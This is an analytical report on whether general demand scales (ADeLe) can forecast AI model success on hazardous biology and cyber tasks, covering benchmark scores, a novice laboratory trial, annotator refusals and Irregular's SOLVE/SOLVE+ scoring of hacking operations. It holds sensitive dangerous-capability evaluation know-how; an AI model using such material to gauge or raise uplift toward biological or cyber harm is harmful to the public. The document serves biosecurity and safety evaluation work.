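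On unseen benchmarks, the demand levels have a clearer lead in ranking. It averages 0.055, but is 0.086 for GPT-4o and only 0.006 for o1. The embeddings fail on these benchmarks. For GPT-4o their AUROC is 0.40, worse than guessing, presumably because the words that were associated with success in the training benchmarks were associated with failure in the new ones.

Results for unseen benchmarks are the most relevant to hazardous tasks, because a set of hazardous-domain tasks is at least as unfamiliar to an assessor as a new benchmark. Withholding only the biology questions of MMLU-Pro is a weaker test, since its chemistry and health questions, written in the same format, remain in the training data. The results for unseen benchmarks differ sharply between kinds of model.

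| Model | Share of questions passed | AUROC, known tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 75% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The last three models reason at length before answering, as today's strongest models do. Predictions for them score about 0.10 lower on unseen benchmarks than on unseen tasks, compared with less than 0.03 lower for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. An evaluator forecasting a current model's results should expect the predictions to score closer to o1's 0.71 than to GPT-4o's 0.83, and possibly lower, since current models are much stronger than o1.

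Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. First, the 20 benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands thinly, so a withheld benchmark often has profiles that were rare in the assessor's training data. Their example is ChemLLMBench, a set of specialised chemistry problems. Second, the battery has too few very hard questions to challenge the best models. The ADeLe team's essay *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026) lists 699 questions with a level 5 demand for knowledge of the natural sciences, but only 61 with a level 5 demand for Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns.

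They suggest that better coverage would make forecasts for new benchmarks as good as those for known tasks. That is plausible but untested. Forecasts for new benchmarks would also be worse if questions with identical profiles had different chances of success in different benchmarks. In that case, more data from ordinary benchmarks wouldn't help with hazardous ones.

### What the 88% measures

Microsoft's summary of the research reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks, for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which was measured on familiar question sets and is not an accuracy. It means that, for a random pair of questions from those sets, one that GPT-4o passed and one that it failed, the assessor gives the passed question the higher probability of success 88% of the time.

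Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right, and it can be high even for a useless predictor. Because o1 passed 84% of the questions, a predictor that always forecast a pass would be right 84% of the time but have an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC needs careful interpretation here because the battery mixes very easy and very hard benchmarks, which makes passes and failures easier to tell apart. GPT-4o passed 99% of the questions in Date Arithmetic and 27% of those in ChemLLMBench. Suppose an assessor knew only which benchmark a question came from and always forecast that benchmark's average pass rate. Its AUROC for GPT-4o would be about 0.81, according to a rough calculation from the pass rates in the Nature paper and the question counts on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page. With the 19 ratings, the AUROC is 0.88.

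By the same numbers, if each question GPT-4o passed is paired with each one it failed, about 90% of the pairs contain questions from different benchmarks. The headline AUROC therefore depends very little on how well the ratings separate passes from failures within a single benchmark, even though that is what an evaluator with one virology test or one collection of hacking puzzles would want to know.

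Predictions from the demand levels scored 0.83 for GPT-4o on benchmarks for which the assessor had no results. The levels seem to be good predictors of whether a new test is easy or hard overall, which would give an evaluator some help in choosing which tests to run.

### How much the cognitive scales add

Zhou and colleagues retrained the forests on four smaller sets of ratings. The first had only Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability, which reflect how familiar, long and guessable a question is. The second had everything except those three. The third had the six ratings that mattered most to the full forests, and the fourth had a single rating, GPT-4o's judgment of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5.

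| Ratings used | AUROC, known tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | AUROC, unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The 16 cognitive and knowledge scales | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most important ratings | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | – |

(The caption for the overall rating's second result places it under unseen benchmarks. But the full method's score beside it, 0.811, is the one for unseen tasks, so the table puts it there.)

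Adding the cognitive and knowledge scales to the other three ratings improves prediction by about 0.10 in all three tests. Adding those three ratings to the cognitive and knowledge scales improves it by only 0.01 to 0.02. Longer and more unusual questions tend to be more demanding in general, so the other scales already capture most of the information in Atypicality and Volume.

This is good evidence that the ratings capture more than length and format. Still, three ratings unrelated to thinking or knowledge achieve well over half of the full method's improvement in AUROC over guessing, except perhaps on unseen benchmarks, where they achieve 58% of it. For o1 on unseen benchmarks, these three reach an AUROC of only 0.60, against 0.71 for all 19 ratings, so the cognitive and knowledge scales matter more for the stronger model.

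The six most important ratings predict success on unseen benchmarks almost as well as all 19. They are Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns; Unguessability; knowledge of the formal sciences; Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction; Logical Reasoning; and Identifying Relevant Information. When Zhou and colleagues added ratings one at a time, starting with the most important, predictions on new material stopped improving after about eight. They suspect overfitting, and also that different benchmarks need different scales. If benchmarks do differ in this way, that is a reason to keep all 18 scales, but the experiment doesn't show that keeping them all improves forecasts for a new domain.

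These forests learn directly from a model's passes and failures and don't use its ability profile. The simple formula from the previous section, which compares abilities with demands, has an average AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106 at its best setting, on the same battery that supplied the abilities. For o1, its AUROC is 0.73. A reader who has only a model's published profile will therefore forecast its results less accurately than the headline figures suggest, and the formula's probabilities can be off by about ten percentage points.

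### Later work with the scales

Several papers from 2026 reuse the approach, including Prunty and colleagues' study of workplace tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* studies propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It represents each prompt by its 18 ADeLe levels, using the ratings to describe the situation a model faces.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses human success rates to set the demand levels. It starts from public test questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is known, and a language model rates their demands with the ADeLe rubrics. The people who took each test were not typical of humanity, so the method uses a language model to help estimate how the world population would have done, then converts the estimated success rates into levels. The result could replace the rule of thumb that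 one person in ten solves a level 2 task, and would be closer to a measurement. Doing this for hazardous-domain tasks would be harder, since few people outside the relevant professions have ever attempted them.

These papers show that other researchers find the scales usable beyond the original experiment, but not that a profile predicts success on a hazardous task.

### Five conditions for transfer

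An evaluator who trains an assessor on ordinary benchmarks and applies it to hazardous-domain tasks relies on five conditions:

1. Raters agree on the levels of the new tasks.
2. The scales cover what makes those tasks hard.
3. The tasks vary in level.
4. Tasks with equal profiles have equal chances of success, whatever their domain.
5. The profile predicts better than simpler measures, such as how long a human needs.

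The existing figures for agreement between raters come from exam questions, so specialists would have to check the levels assigned to hazardous tasks. The quality of the annotator model also affects the forecasts. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's ratings with DeepSeek-V3's, the AUROC on unseen tasks hardly changed, at 0.809. With ratings from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell to 0.764. An evaluator whose usual annotator refuses to read dangerous material can therefore switch to another strong model without making the forecasts much worse, at least on ordinary questions.

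Prediction depends more on consistent levels than on correct ones. If an annotator rates every question in every field one level too high, the assessor learns that questions rated level 4 are easier than the scale's definition of that level. But if the annotator overrates only virology, perhaps because the vocabulary looks forbidding, an assessor trained on exam questions will predict too many failures in virology. Comparing a language model's ratings with specialists' ratings on virology tasks alone might not reveal this, because the specialists could overrate those tasks too. A better check would be to have the same people rate hazardous and ordinary tasks in one mixed batch.

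**Coverage.** A forecast can't account for a difficulty that no scale measures. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics don't fully cover navigation and leave out abilities that involve images or robots. They also excluded from their battery tasks that call for long written answers or have several valid solutions, because automatic graders handle these badly. Writing a protocol for growing a virus and developing a working attack on a computer network are tasks with both features.

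Evaluators can test coverage by looking at the assessor's mistakes. For example, if a model regularly fails tasks that require it to recover from an earlier error, but passes others with the same forecast, the scales are missing error recovery as a demand. Adding a rating for it should then improve forecasts on tasks the assessor hasn't seen. If no such addition helps, the remaining errors are probably due to chance. Some always will be, since most models give different answers when asked the same question twice.

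**Variation in level.** If every task in a set has the same profile, as in the earlier example of a virology test, an assessor gives them all the same forecast, so its AUROC within the set is exactly 0.5. A single rating also can't help distinguish tasks if it is the same for all of them. For example, unguessability was one of the two most useful ratings in all three model families, but it is 75 for every question in a test made up entirely of four-option questions.

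Evaluators could borrow Zhou and colleagues' standard for variation, which counts a benchmark as sensitive to a scale if the average level on that scale is at least 2 and the standard deviation is at least 1. Ordinary benchmarks often fail this standard on the abilities they are supposed to test. MedCalcBench, a set of medical calculations, is sensitive only to Attention and Scan, so results on it depend mainly on finding the right details in a patient's notes. Six of the 20 benchmarks aren't sensitive to any scale. A test of dangerous biological knowledge could easily have the same problem, because its designers will usually aim for questions that are all at expert level.

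The demand levels must also be near the limit of what the model can do. GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of the questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, so there was little variation in its success to predict. As models improve, evaluators will need harder tasks for the ratings to remain useful.

An assessor that predicts success from demand profiles alone gives the same forecast for any two questions with the same profile. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model passes 70% of the questions in a general biology set and 45% of those in a laboratory troubleshooting set, and that every question in both sets has the same profile. An assessor trained on the general biology set would forecast a 70% chance of success on each troubleshooting question, which is 25 points too high. The evaluator would then overestimate how helpful the model is in a laboratory. If the pass rates were reversed,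 the evaluator would underestimate the model by 25 points, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Several things could cause such a gap. Troubleshooting may need hands-on experience that no scale covers. Even if the scales were complete, the gap could arise because the developer trained the model heavily on textbooks and hardly at all on laboratory records, a difference the natural sciences scale is too coarse to register, or because the model refuses some of the questions.

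Pooled results can hide the problem. An assessor trained on equal numbers of questions from both sets would forecast a 57.5% chance of success on every question. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated over the two sets together, since the model passes 57.5% of the questions overall, but they would be 12.5 percentage points too low for general biology and 12.5 too high for troubleshooting. The low calibration errors that Zhou and colleagues report for unseen benchmarks could conceal such errors wherever forecasts that are too high and too low fall in the same probability band. Tests of the method on hazardous tasks should therefore report calibration separately for each domain.

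Detecting a gap of this size doesn't take many tasks. With 100 troubleshooting questions, a pass rate of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a forecast of 70% would be clearly wrong. If the gap is similar at every demand level, the evaluator can correct it by lowering all the forecasts. If it differs between levels, the assessor needs retraining on results from the hazardous domain. Both remedies require running the model on the kind of task the profile was meant to forecast, though perhaps on far fewer of them.

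On ordinary benchmarks, rating a task on 18 scales predicts success better than simpler methods do, which it must to justify the extra work. It beats a single difficulty rating by 0.11 on both known and unseen tasks. It also beats that rating combined with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use. The combination scored 0.765 on known tasks and 0.748 on unseen ones.

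Human completion time is a more serious alternative to demand profiles because evaluators already use it. The evaluation group METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a task and relates that time to whether a model succeeds. In an essay, the ADeLe team describes this measure as very similar to the Volume scale and argues that a single dimension has limited predictive power. The published results support that argument only indirectly, because neither the essay nor the ablations above include a forest trained on Volume alone. Volume ratings are also a language model's estimates of how long tasks take, which are a poorer measure than timing people.

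Volume ranked seventh in importance for the Llama models, tenth for OpenAI's, and outside the top ten for the small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which only partly supports the essay's claim that it is very predictive. Most questions in the battery are short, whereas agent tasks can take minutes to days, so time could matter much more for agent tasks. A fair comparison would be to train one assessor on measured human time and another on the full profile, using the same hazardous tasks, and then test whether the profile still improves predictions once time is known.

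### The state of direct evidence

No published study appears to have applied all 18 rubrics to tasks from more than one hazardous domain. There is therefore no direct evidence that a given demand profile corresponds to the same chance of success in biology, cyber operations and autonomous action, or to the same chance in those domains as in an exam.

Only a few parts of the original battery resemble hazardous tasks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists 447 general biology questions, 345 on computer science, and 380 on retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients that would produce it. Retrosynthesis is perhaps the closest to a hazardous skill, since the same reasoning applies to medicines and poisons. No set is devoted to cyber operations or to agents that act over many steps.

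A direct test would take fairly little extra work for an organisation that already runs dangerous-capability evaluations. It could train an assessor for one current model on the existing battery, rate its own biology, cyber and autonomy tasks with the rubrics, and record the assessor's forecasts before running the model on those tasks. Comparing the forecasts' AUROC and calibration error within each domain with those of forecasts based on human completion time would show how much of the method's success on exam questions carries over.

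## Do general demand scales fit biological tasks?

Biological evaluations range from four-option multiple-choice questions about facts to trials in which novices attempt laboratory work. An annotator can apply the DeLeAn rubrics to any of the written tests, but the levels describe some kinds of biological knowledge poorly, and no scale covers work done by hand.

### The tests and their current scores

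The simplest format is the multiple-choice knowledge test. The biology part of WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark) has 1,273 four-option questions. Its makers removed sensitive information before publishing it, so it measures knowledge close to hazardous knowledge. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 84% for what was then Amazon's most capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports almost the same score, 84.8%, for a much stronger model on 400 WMDP questions, but doesn't state how many were about biology.

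Other tests cover protocols, the written procedures for experiments. Each question in ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection, contains a published protocol with a step altered or removed and a description of the failed result. The model must work out how to fix the procedure. Nova Premier scored 48% on the multiple-choice version and 23% on BioLP-Bench, which also requires finding mistakes in protocols but has no answer options.

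Guessing explains part of these differences. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Nova Premier's 84% on WMDP then corresponds to a k of 79%, and its 48% on ProtocolQA corresponds to 31% if that test also has four options. Correcting for guessing shrinks the gap between the two protocol tests from 25 points to 8, but widens the gap between WMDP and ProtocolQA.

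OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model has to write its own answer. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. GPT-6 Astra, released a year later, scored 41%.

The Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, created the Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 56%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a score of 52% on the text-only questions for Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that even Code World Model, which did no better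 than other open models, roughly matched the experts.

Newer tests measure knowledge that is hard to find in print. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write protocols they had used themselves and to add realistic errors. World-Class Bio covers niche facts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in June, scored higher than any human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

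| Test | Format | Human experts | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Four options | – | 84% (Nova Premier) |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | – | 48% (Nova Premier) |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten | Written answer | 42% (median) | 41% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| BioLP-Bench | Written answer | – | 23% (Nova Premier) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | 22% (mean) | 56% (GPT-6 Astra) |
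| OpenAI's tacit knowledge test | Four options | 80% (consensus) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Written answer | 36% (80th percentile) | 48% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Select all true statements | All below the model | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| World-Class Bio | Written answer | All below the model | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

These scores are hard to reconcile with levels based on how many people can solve a task. Experts did much better on the rewritten ProtocolQA than on the virology test, whereas GPT-6 Astra did much worse. A single scale based on human success would put the two tests in the wrong order of difficulty for the model. The comparison is rough because the experts and the marking differed, but a demand profile would need another scale that rates the protocol questions as harder.

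Some biological tests now require an agent to carry out a whole job on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had agents write code for laboratory robots and design DNA fragments for assembly, among other tasks. Every agent beat the median expert on every task.

### Rating one question

The following invented question is typical of routine diagnostic work:

*A laboratory tests nasal swabs for influenza with PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Each run includes a control tube that contains water instead of a sample. Today the control turned positive after 36 rounds of copying, while the positive patient samples needed 22 to 25. The technician repeated the run with a new bottle of water and changed nothing else, and the control stayed negative. What is the most likely cause? (a) The test also reacts to human genetic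 material. (b) The first bottle of water contained a trace of the target. (c) The machine's detector is faulty. (d) The patient samples contained too little virus.*

The answer is (b), because only the water changed. A plausible set of ratings, based on the rubrics' wording, would be:

| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Sciences | 4 | Undergraduates learn how PCR works and what a late positive means |
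| Applied Sciences | 3 | The solver needs some idea of how a test laboratory uses controls |
| Formal Sciences | 0 | The answer doesn't depend on mathematics or computing |
| Logical Reasoning | 3 | The solver has to link several premises to rule out three options |
| Spatio-physical Reasoning | 0 | There is nothing to picture or rotate |
| Volume | 1 | A competent person would need less than a minute |
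| Atypicality | 2 | Textbooks contain similar questions but probably not this one |
| Unguessability | 75 | There are four options |

Another rater might move some of these ratings by a level, but the profile predicts that a model with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology and moderate reasoning ability would probably pass, and that a model lacking either could fail.

Removing the four options would raise Unguessability to 100. It would also make the question more demanding in another way, since the solver would have to think of contamination without seeing it listed. OpenAI describes its rewritten ProtocolQA as harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice version, and the loss of lucky guesses may not account for all of the extra difficulty. An evaluator could check by giving a model both versions of the same questions. If its score fell by more than guessing explains when the options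 were removed, the options had also been lowering the demand.

The Unguessability rubric also has no rule for questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test, where the test-taker must select every correct statement. Under the rubric, annotators count the options, so they would probably rate a question with five statements 80. But five statements allow 32 possible selections, so someone choosing at random would fail about 97% of the time. Evaluators can easily correct the rating by hand, and they should, because assessors rely heavily on it.

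### Where the knowledge scale stops working

The top level of the natural sciences scale, 5+, covers anything that people typically learn in "graduate education or beyond". One of the rubric's examples at this level is the six flavours of quark, which many popular science books list. World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that SecureBio attributes to a handful of specialists worldwide, would receive the same rating.

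The rule that ties levels to shares of people implies that about 240,000 people in a world of eight billion could solve a level 5 task. Each further level divides that number by ten, so a fact that only about 24 people know belongs at level 9. Because the ratings stop at 5, a model with graduate textbook knowledge and a model with the knowledge of those 24 specialists could pass very different questions at the same recorded level.

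Without levels 6 to 9, the scale can't distinguish between tasks at the top of the range, the tasks on which the strongest models now differ. Adding those levels would fix this in principle, but specialists would have to write the examples and judge how many people know each fact.

Tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and seldom write down, causes a different problem. Suppose the influenza control turned positive only when one technician loaded the tubes, because she opened the patient samples beside it and tiny droplets drifted in. An experienced colleague might spot this at once. A rater who goes by conceptual depth would choose level 2 or 3, because a school pupil could understand the idea. A rater who goes by where people usually learn it would find no suitable level, because they learn it at the bench rather than in a course.

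OpenAI built a test of tacit knowledge with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its 60 questions are meant to be obscure to people outside the field, and some have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol. Such questions show that tacit knowledge can partly be put into words and used to test a model. The DeLeAn rubrics could cover it with a separate scale for how much hands-on experience a solver usually needs. On that scale, the textbook version of the influenza question might be a 1 and the droplet version a 3 or 4, although their natural sciences ratings would be similar.

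Manual skill is further from what the rubrics measure. Spatio-physical Reasoning covers understanding and predicting how objects move, but not the dexterity needed to move them. This omission matters even when a language model only gives advice, because the harm an evaluator is worried about requires the user's manual work to succeed. A profile of the model's written task doesn't include that work.

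Robots can do some of this manual work. Liu and colleagues ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a liquid-handling robot, and in three experiments the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. In a laboratory with such a robot, a manual task becomes a programming task, which the scales describe better. The demand profile of a biological goal can therefore depend on the equipment available.

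### What item response theory found in WMDP

Item response theory can also help show what makes biological questions hard. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter model described earlier to 29 models' answers to the 1,273 WMDP biology questions.

Their "difficulty" needs careful reading. They model the chance of a safe response, and on WMDP a wrong answer counts as safe. A high difficulty therefore means that even relatively safe models tend to answer correctly, so the hardest items in their sense are the easiest biology questions. If P is the chance of a wrong answer, the chance of a correct one is

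1 − P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a((−θ) − (−b))))

so reversing the signs of θ and b turns the safety scale into an ordinary scale of biological knowledge.

Spagliardi and colleagues found that questions varied more in discrimination on WMDP than on any of the other five benchmarks they studied. Most WMDP questions separated the models weakly, and a few separated them strongly. By choosing each question based on a model's earlier answers, the team needed only 78 questions to rank ten held-out models much as the full test did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

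Picking 78 questions at random gave 0.86, and a fixed set of 78 chosen with the paper's main item-response method gave 0.85. Most of the reduction in questions on WMDP therefore comes from redundancy in the test and would be possible without estimating difficulty.

Spagliardi and colleagues don't show why a question is easy or hard, because their analysis doesn't connect the fitted difficulties to specialist knowledge, reasoning or any other feature of a question's content. They call the difficulties interpretable because models answer the more difficult items safely less often, but that is nearly the definition of difficulty in their statistical model. As usual in item response theory, the values also depend on which models were tested.

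The DeLeAn rubrics could help find such a connection. Rating the whole set on 18 scales would take 22,914 ratings, less than a tenth of the number Zhou and colleagues collected. An analyst could then test whether the levels predict the sign-reversed difficulties. If they did, the ratings would describe something real about biological questions. If most questions had nearly the same profile but very different difficulties, the scales would be missing whatever makes some questions harder than others, such as how often a fact appears in training data.

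### From written answers to the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with real laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. Of these, they randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

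The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, with no protocols and no instruction beyond safety and general AI training. The five tasks were measuring liquids with a pipette, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at the middle three. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

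Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. At growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they added later, they estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

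The trial is weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also more than a year old. The trial does show that most novices didn't come close to completing the work, even with models chosen partly for their high scores on two written tests, ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test.

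One reason is that experts write the test questions. Each question identifies the problem, uses the right terms and includes the relevant observations. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask and recognise a bad answer. The influenza question already describes the two runs and the new bottle of water, so its demand profile leaves out the step of deciding to repeat the run with new water. For a novice, who might never have thought of it, that step would be the most demanding part of the work.

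Mistakes also add up over a long procedure. If a model gives good advice on 90% of decisions and a procedure needs ten, all ten will be right only 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A user who can spot and repeat a failed step will do better, and the trial allowed unlimited attempts, but novices often lack the knowledge to spot the failure.

Biological tasks also require manual skill. A written question about preparing a series of diluted dyes would rate low on every scale, yet so many participants failed the pipetting task at first that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day to let them move on. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

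However, lack of manual skill doesn't explain all the results. The clearest sign of benefit from AI was in growing cells, which depends heavily on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Much of the difficulty in that task lies in analysing sequences and choosing fragments, which a text-based profile should be able to capture.

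The trial's participants had access to o4-mini, and a version of that model wrote the robot scripts that assembled DNA for Liu and colleagues. The tasks weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that a model's results also depend on whether a novice is typing questions or an expert has set it up as an agent.

General reasoning ability also played some part in the lab work. Among participants without AI, those with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to grow cells successfully. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped strong and weak reasoners differently, though the trial was too small to settle this. Their data give only limited support to the idea that clever novices would gain the most from a model that supplies facts.

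Other studies use only computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took existing biology benchmarks with a model's help, and Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. These trials include the user's questions and judgment of the answers, but not the manual work. Rating their tasks would require two profiles, one for what the model has to supply and one for what the person still has to do.

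### Who can rate these tasks?

An annotating model may refuse to rate the questions. SecureBio (2026) found that two models refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions in its pathogen and molecular biology sets. Rating a question is less dangerous than answering it, but the rating instructions tell the annotator to reason about what the task requires, which can come close to solving it.

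Confidentiality further restricts the choice of annotator. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists World-Class Bio, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test as non-public, and OpenAI hasn't published its tacit knowledge questions. Publication could let future models memorise the answers. Sending the questions to another company's model carries a similar risk, especially since the standard Unguessability prompt includes the reference answer.

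An evaluator could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. That keeps the questions private but doesn't prevent refusals. In its developer's conversational tests, Beam refused or deflected 89% of harmful requests and complied with only 82% of harmless ones. Developers also have versions of their models without trained refusals, and OpenAI gave SecureBio access to such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model like this may be the most practical annotator for hazardous biology, if the developer agrees.

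Annotators may also lack the expertise to rate biological tasks. If virologists average only 22% on a virology test, an AI researcher or a general-purpose model may not know what its questions require. The usual reply is that rating a task is easier than solving it, since an annotator can recognise a graduate-level topic without knowing the answer. Zhou and colleagues' check on GPT-4o's rating errors gives this some support, though less for the natural sciences.

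The rubrics' own examples show where the reply fails. One asks for the fewest pieces that can result from cutting a 2,019-sided polygon along certain diagonals. It is rated 5+ for logical reasoning but only 1 for spatial reasoning, because raters should consider the least demanding solution, which needs hardly any visualisation. A rater who didn't know that solution would probably give a much higher spatial rating. The Atypicality rubric includes a long question about "neurolinguistic processing models" that amounts to asking which part of the brain is active when people learn new words. Similar jargon could mislead someone rating a virology question.

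Tacit questions are especially hard to rate without the answer. A failed experiment may seem to call for advanced theory when the cause is a badly mixed sample, or may seem routine when only three laboratories have seen the problem. The rater needs the answer and an explanation of how an expert would reach it. Rating is then easier than solving, but the material is more sensitive and a model is more likely to refuse to rate it.

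The people who write the questions already have this information. Virologists wrote the virology test, for example, and reviewed one another's work. Question writers could assign levels as they write, and a second specialist could rate the same questions independently. The organisation could then publish the levels and the agreement between raters while keeping the questions secret.

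## Do cyber tasks need scales of their own?

Cyber tasks should suit ADeLe better than laboratory work does, because an agent can carry them out entirely on a computer. But cyber evaluators already have scales for their own field. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities, published SOLVE, a scoring system for hacking puzzles, in 2025 and extended it to whole operations in 2026 as SOLVE+. SOLVE+ deliberately leaves out general skills such as programming, whereas ADeLe has no scale specific to security.

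### Scoring single puzzles

SOLVE scores puzzles in which the solver has to find a weakness in a program and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the weakness. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* lists four components, each scored from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to read, how hard the weakness is to find, how hard the exploit is to write, and how much expert knowledge the solver needs, for example of cryptography. The total stays close to the highest of the four scores. Irregular wants to be able to say that a model reliably solves puzzles at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

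Scorers have to know the solution, so scoring is slow. But knowing the solution avoids a problem that arose with virology questions, where a rater who can't solve a task may misjudge what it requires. The requirement also means that nobody can score a search for an unknown flaw in real software until someone has found the flaw. An ADeLe annotator would have the same difficulty.

Irregular checked SOLVE against human results from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian hacking competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one puzzle. Across 16 puzzles, SOLVE scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each puzzle and 72% of the variation in how long the first team took to solve it, with both measures on logarithmic scales. Each human measure accounted for 88% of the variation in the other, so no scoring system could be expected to do much better.

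This is a more direct comparison with human results than Zhou and colleagues made for ADeLe, whose levels are based on a rule of thumb about how many people could solve a task. The sample is still small, though, and Irregular selected it after the competition. Irregular says the scores are comparable to the difficulty labels that the puzzles' creators had assigned. The scores' main advantages over such labels are that they can be compared between competitions and show where the difficulty lies.

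### Scoring whole operations

A real attack involves more than finding and exploiting a weakness. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds four capabilities to those two: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), operational security (staying undetected), social engineering (manipulating people), and planning and orchestration. The six capabilities have 21 parts in total.

The scorer divides an operation into steps and uses a table of descriptions to give each part a score. For the breadth of a search, for example, 0 means the task supplies the target's details, and 10 means the target actively hides and almost nothing is apparent at first. Each capability's score is a weighted average of the part scores. Scores below 4 are for newcomers to security research, 4 to 6.9 for experienced researchers, 7 to 8.9 for experts, and 9 or more for the very best.

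Irregular then combines the capability scores, c₁ to cₙ, into one score for the step:

step score = ln(exp(c₁) + … + exp(cₙ) − (n − 1))

Here n is 5, because planning and orchestration gets a single score for the whole operation. The exponential makes each extra point count about 2.7 times as much as the one before, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. Since exp(0) is 1, the formula subtracts n − 1 so that capabilities the step doesn't need add nothing to its difficulty.

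Suppose a step scores 3.0 for exploit development, 1.9 for operational security and 0 for the other three. The exponentials are 20.1, 6.7 and three 1s, which add up to 29.8. Subtracting 4 leaves 25.8, whose logarithm is 3.2. The first two rows below are Irregular's own examples, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Capability scores above zero | Step score |
|---|---|
| 3.0 and 1.9 | 3.2 |
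| 3.0 and 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 8.0 and 3.0 | 8.0 |
| 3.0 for all five | 4.6 |

The same formula combines the steps into a score for the operation. Irregular then adds a fifth of the orchestration score, up to two points.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step espionage operation modelled on a Russian group. The hardest step scores 3.4, while the whole operation scores 5.4. Orchestration, which scores 4.2, adds about 0.8 to the total, so the ten steps together account for about 4.6. A newcomer could therefore do any one of the steps, but the whole operation calls for an experienced researcher.

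The hardest capability dominates within a step, but the number of steps strongly affects the total. Ten steps at 3.0 total 5.3 before orchestration, and ten steps at 8.0 total 10.3. The total also depends on how the scorer divides the operation, because splitting one step into two of the same difficulty can raise it by as much as 0.7. Irregular recommends centring each step on one main capability, which limits the scorer's freedom but doesn't remove it.

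### One total or separate demands

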